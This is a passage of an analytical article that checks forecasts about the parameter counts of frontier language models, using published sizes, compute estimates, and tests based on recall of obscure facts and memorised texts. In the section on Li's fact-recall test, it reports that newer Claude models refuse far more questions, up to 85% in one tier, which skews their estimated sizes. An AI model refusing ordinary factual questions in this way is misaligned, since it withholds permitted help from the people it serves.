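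Demand may not have eased as much as Erdil expected. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Spending grows more slowly than token use because prices fall, but a shortage of capacity still favours models that need little computation per token.

Erdil also argued that better chips would make larger models worthwhile. As computation gets cheaper, developers can afford to use more of it for each answer, and Erdil expected larger models to benefit more from the increase. A small model might perform better on a tight budget, but it could lose coherence over long texts or miss complex patterns needed to solve hard problems.

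Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for one way of using a larger budget, which is to let the model try each problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model one tenth the size can make ten attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one. If the smaller model solves a problem 20% of the time, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so the larger model would need an 89% success rate on its one attempt to match it. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best model for a fixed budget was much smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla law implies.

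That is a problem for Erdil's argument but doesn't refute it. All 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The formula also counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt was right. Erdil was mainly concerned with long, difficult reasoning, where a small model may fail on every attempt.

Erdil thought cost would limit how large models grew. By the article's estimate, a model 50 times the size of GPT-4, with around 100 trillion parameters, could run on existing chips at 10 to 20 tokens a second for $3,000 per million tokens. That comes to between $108 and $216 an hour, which Erdil thought was getting close to the cost of hiring a person. Each token would cost 300 times as much as one from GPT-4o. Erdil guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and more test-time compute would beat it for most customers, but called this speculation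 and advised against putting much weight on it.

### The two predictions

Erdil ended with two predictions:

1. There was around an 80% chance that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.
2. There was about a 60% chance that frontier model sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the initial release of those models.

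Erdil expected the next generation of models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, to match or slightly exceed GPT-4's size. That would be a large jump from the models of December 2024. By Erdil's estimates, frontier models would have to grow at least 4.5-fold from Sonnet's size, or ninefold from GPT-4o's, in about six months. Such growth would take about 20 or 80 times as much training compute if the proportion of active parameters and the number of training tokens per active parameter stayed the same. Developers could avoid most of that increase by adding experts without using more of them per token, as DeepSeek did.

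Erdil's arguments give better reasons to expect models to stop shrinking than to expect them to grow again so quickly. Once a one-time cause has had its full effect, models stay at their new size. Of the reasons Erdil gave, only better chips and larger inference budgets would make models grow again, and neither was likely to change enough in six months.

The second prediction is more cautious than it may look. At the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, sizes would grow about twelvefold in three years, so Erdil saw a 40% chance that they would grow almost that fast or faster. The three years would end in the first half of 2028 if the new models had arrived when Erdil expected.

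## Model sizes in 2025 and 2026, and how the predictions fared

When Erdil made the two predictions, the largest frontier model of known size was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. By July 2026, Moonshot had published a model seven times as large.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
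| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | first half of 2026 | 1.6 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output |

The two Kimi totals are official figures from Moonshot AI's model pages, *Kimi-K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3*. DeepSeek (2026) announced the V4.1-Flash figures. The V4-Pro total appears in PyTorchKR's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, and Li uses the same number. According to the post, V4.1-Flash has a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters, which implies about 50 billion for V4-Pro.

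Other companies' models grew too. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) lists Mistral's December 2025 flagship at 675 billion parameters, up from 123 billion a year earlier. The GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai grew from 355 billion to 744 billion parameters.

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight frontier model to pass GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters. On many benchmarks, it finished just behind the best closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is the same size.

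These models need far less arithmetic per token than dense models with the same total number of parameters. K3 uses about a quarter as many parameters for each token as Llama 3.1, and less than 40% of the 270 billion in GPT-4's leaked design. The technical paper *Kimi K2* reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute, although Kimi K2 has more than half as many total parameters as GPT-4.

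K3 also casts doubt on inferring total size from speed. At launch it produced 62 tokens a second, almost exactly the speed of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erdil guessed had 400 billion parameters. Moonshot may have had better chips and software than Anthropic had in 2024, so the similar speeds do not show that Sonnet was also very large. But a model with few active parameters can have a very large total size and still run at that speed.

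Smaller models stayed competitive. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion parameters. In September 2026 DeepSeek began phasing out V4-Pro and sending its users' requests to V4.1-Flash, a model a third of the size. DeepSeek reported better benchmark results for V4.1-Flash and said that tests by several parties had found it better on performance, cost and speed. PyTorchKR points out that DeepSeek did not publish the test data. The arrangement is also temporary, because DeepSeek plans a larger V4.1-Pro. V4.1-Flash is itself nearly twice the size of its predecessor, the 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash.

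### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest chat model, is the best candidate for a closed model bigger than GPT-4. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer service in July. It never gave a parameter count. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. If OpenAI kept the same share of parameters active and the same number of training tokens per parameter, the model would have grown by the square root of ten, from 1.8 trillion parameters to about 5.7 trillion. OpenAI could have made other choices, but with that much compute and that price, GPT-4.5 was very probably larger than GPT-4.

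Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (a common nickname for Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and saw this as a disaster. But the newsletter post extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well on benchmarks as expected from its extra compute. Other companies had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

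Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first model in the series to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. It attributes the drop to better post-training, the stage after a model learns to predict text (pre-training). Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training with $2 million of the old kind.

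OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

That means smaller than GPT-4.5, but not necessarily smaller than GPT-4. Epoch AI's analysis gives no parameter counts, and a tenth of GPT-4.5's pre-training compute would still be about as much as GPT-4 used. Scaling Moonshot's recipe for Kimi K2 to that much compute would give a model with about 2.7 trillion parameters.

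xAI has been more open about size. Its head, Elon Musk, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. These were spoken remarks without technical documentation, but Musk was in a position to know. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-6, and Anthropic has not published those of its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models.

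### Estimates from obscure facts

Li's test estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. Its estimates for several closed models from 2025 are slightly above GPT-4's reported size.

| Model | Accuracy | Implied size | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (reasoning) | 70.7% | 850 billion | 265 billion–2.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 614 billion–6.3 trillion |
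| Grok-3 | 76.8% | 2.1 trillion | 642 billion–6.6 trillion |
| o3 | 76.9% | 2.1 trillion | 650 billion–6.7 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 943 billion–9.6 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |

Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters is well within the band for Grok-3. Li warns that estimates above a trillion are even less certain than the bands show, because very few of the open models used to fit the line are that large.

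The estimates for Claude models are often much too low, because refusals count as wrong answers and Anthropic's newer models refuse far more often. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth of the seven difficulty tiers, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With reasoning turned off, the estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to refusals and treats the figures as lower bounds.

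The effect can be large. Opus 4's accuracy of 51.1% implies only 49 billion parameters, while Opus 4.1's accuracy with reasoning implies 850 billion, even though Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of the same model. Models that always guess, by contrast, score higher because some of their guesses are right. GPT-4.1 almost never declined to answer, which may have inflated its estimated size of 2.2 trillion parameters.

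OpenAI's models did not grow steadily either, if the estimates are right. GPT-5.1 scored 68.7%, almost the same as the original GPT-4. That implies about 634 billion parameters, a third of the estimate for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5.5 then rose to 4.7 trillion. To check whether such models were related, Li took the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, as expected of two versions of one model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that OpenAI had retrained or substantially changed the model. Each comparison uses only a few dozen questions, so the results are suggestive at best.

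### Lower bounds from memorised books

Nikolić used famous texts instead of obscure facts. Almost every large model trains on many copies of *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, so differences in how well models remember them should come mainly from their size. Nikolić took 37 such texts, gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 words and asked for the next word. This produced an accuracy for every combination of text and fragment length, both raw and relative to the model's accuracy on four obscure recent works. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many related measurements, reduced these 444 numbers to a single score, z. On 19 dense open-weight models, Nikolić fitted:

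size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. The method is less accurate for mixtures of experts, so Nikolić gives only a lower bound for closed models, which might be dense or mixtures of experts. The bound is either half the size given by the formula or the size of the largest dense model that the closed model clearly beats, whichever is larger. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

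Nikolić concludes from the bounds that Google and Anthropic greatly enlarged their models while OpenAI and Alibaba kept theirs the same size. The bound is 104 billion parameters for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, the bounds are 405 billion and 433 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion, and the flagship of Alibaba's Qwen series has a bound of 104 billion.

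That conclusion is too strong for OpenAI. Four of the open models in the study also have a bound of 111 billion, and their true sizes are 397 billion, 400 billion, 424 billion and 1 trillion. OpenAI could have more than doubled the size of its models without changing the bound, by adding experts and using a smaller share of them for each token. GPT-5.3's bound of 217 billion also doesn't fit a fixed ceiling.

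The study is more useful as a check on other estimates. GPT-4o's score is close to those of the three open models with about 400 billion parameters, which again suggests that Erdil's estimate of 200 billion was too low. The study gives Claude Sonnet 4 a lower bound of 405 billion parameters, while the model's accuracy on Li's questions implies 49 billion, so refusals must have badly distorted Li's estimate. But no bound in the study comes near 1.8 trillion. The largest dense models available for comparison have 405 billion parameters, so the method has little power to show that a closed model is larger than GPT-4.

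### Did most next-generation models exceed GPT-4?

Erdil gave this an 80% chance and expected the models to come out in the first half of 2025. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, but GPT-5 came out in August, about five weeks after that period ended. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5, so it seems fair to count it as well. Models could also be chosen by performance. Those that set new records on Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks in the first half of 2025 included Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and o3 in April.

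| Model | Release | Evidence about size | Above 1.8 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion (Musk); 2.1 trillion (Li's estimate) | probably |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute (estimate) | very probably |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3.0 trillion (Li's estimate) | probably |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion (official) | no |
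| o3 | April 2025 | 2.1 trillion (Li's estimate) | slightly better than even |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | at least 850 billion (Li's estimate for Opus 4.1) | unclear |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.0 trillion (Li's estimate) | slightly better than even |

Judging by these seven models, the prediction is more likely right than wrong. Estimates of 2 to 3 trillion parameters also fit well with Erdil's description of the next generation as returning to GPT-4's size or slightly exceeding it. But the case rests on closed models, whose sizes nobody outside the companies can confirm. Erdil had used open-weight models as evidence that frontier models had shrunk, so they can reasonably be counted here too. In that case, DeepSeek's R1, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3, and Kimi K2 join Llama 4 Maverick below the threshold, and it becomes doubtful that most models are above it.

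The result also depends on the size assumed for GPT-4. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters and the errors in Li's estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a model is larger than GPT-4 is about 56% for GPT-5, 59% for Grok 3 and 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li's own estimate for GPT-4 is only 620 billion. Using that estimate, and allowing for errors in both models' estimates, the chances rise to about 87%, 88% and 94%.

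Using the same test for both models avoids relying on a leak and cancels out any bias that affects all closed models. However, GPT-4 probably had unused capacity, which makes 620 billion too low a threshold. Erdil's prediction was about parameters, and the article put GPT-4's count at 1.8 trillion, so that is the fairer threshold.

### Will frontier models grow less than tenfold?

Erdil put the chance of this at 60% for the three years after the next generation's first release. That period ends in February 2028 if the generation began with Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, or in August 2028 if it began with GPT-5.

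A reasonable starting size is 3 trillion parameters, which is both Musk's figure for Grok 3 and Li's estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prediction would fail if a frontier model reached 30 trillion before the period ended. If GPT-4.5 had 5.7 trillion and were used as the starting point instead, the limit would be 57 trillion.

No model known by December 2026 is close to either. Li's highest estimates are 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for its Pro version, and the largest published size is 2.8 trillion. Tenfold growth in three years is 2.15-fold a year. Moonshot's largest model grew faster than that, 2.8-fold in the year from K2 to K3, though it was partly catching up with closed models. The highest estimate rose 1.6-fold in the roughly 13 months from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5, but the uncertainty bands are wide enough to allow either no growth or growth well above the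 2.15-fold annual limit.

Whether a model with 30 trillion parameters is practical depends mostly on how many of them are active. If 15% were active, as in GPT-4, and the ratio of training tokens to active parameters also matched GPT-4's, training would take about 6 × 10^27 operations. Josh You told Transformer that the first pre-training run of even 10^27 would probably not happen before 2027. If only 3.7% were active, as in K3, and the token ratio stayed the same, training would take only about 3.6 × 10^26. Running the model would still be a problem, because at one byte per parameter it would fill the memory of 213 H200 chips.

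Li's current test may not be able to detect a model that large. The best models correctly answer at most about 28% of the questions in the hardest tier. A model that matched them there and got every question right in the other six tiers would score about 90%, which corresponds to only 13 trillion parameters on the fitted line.
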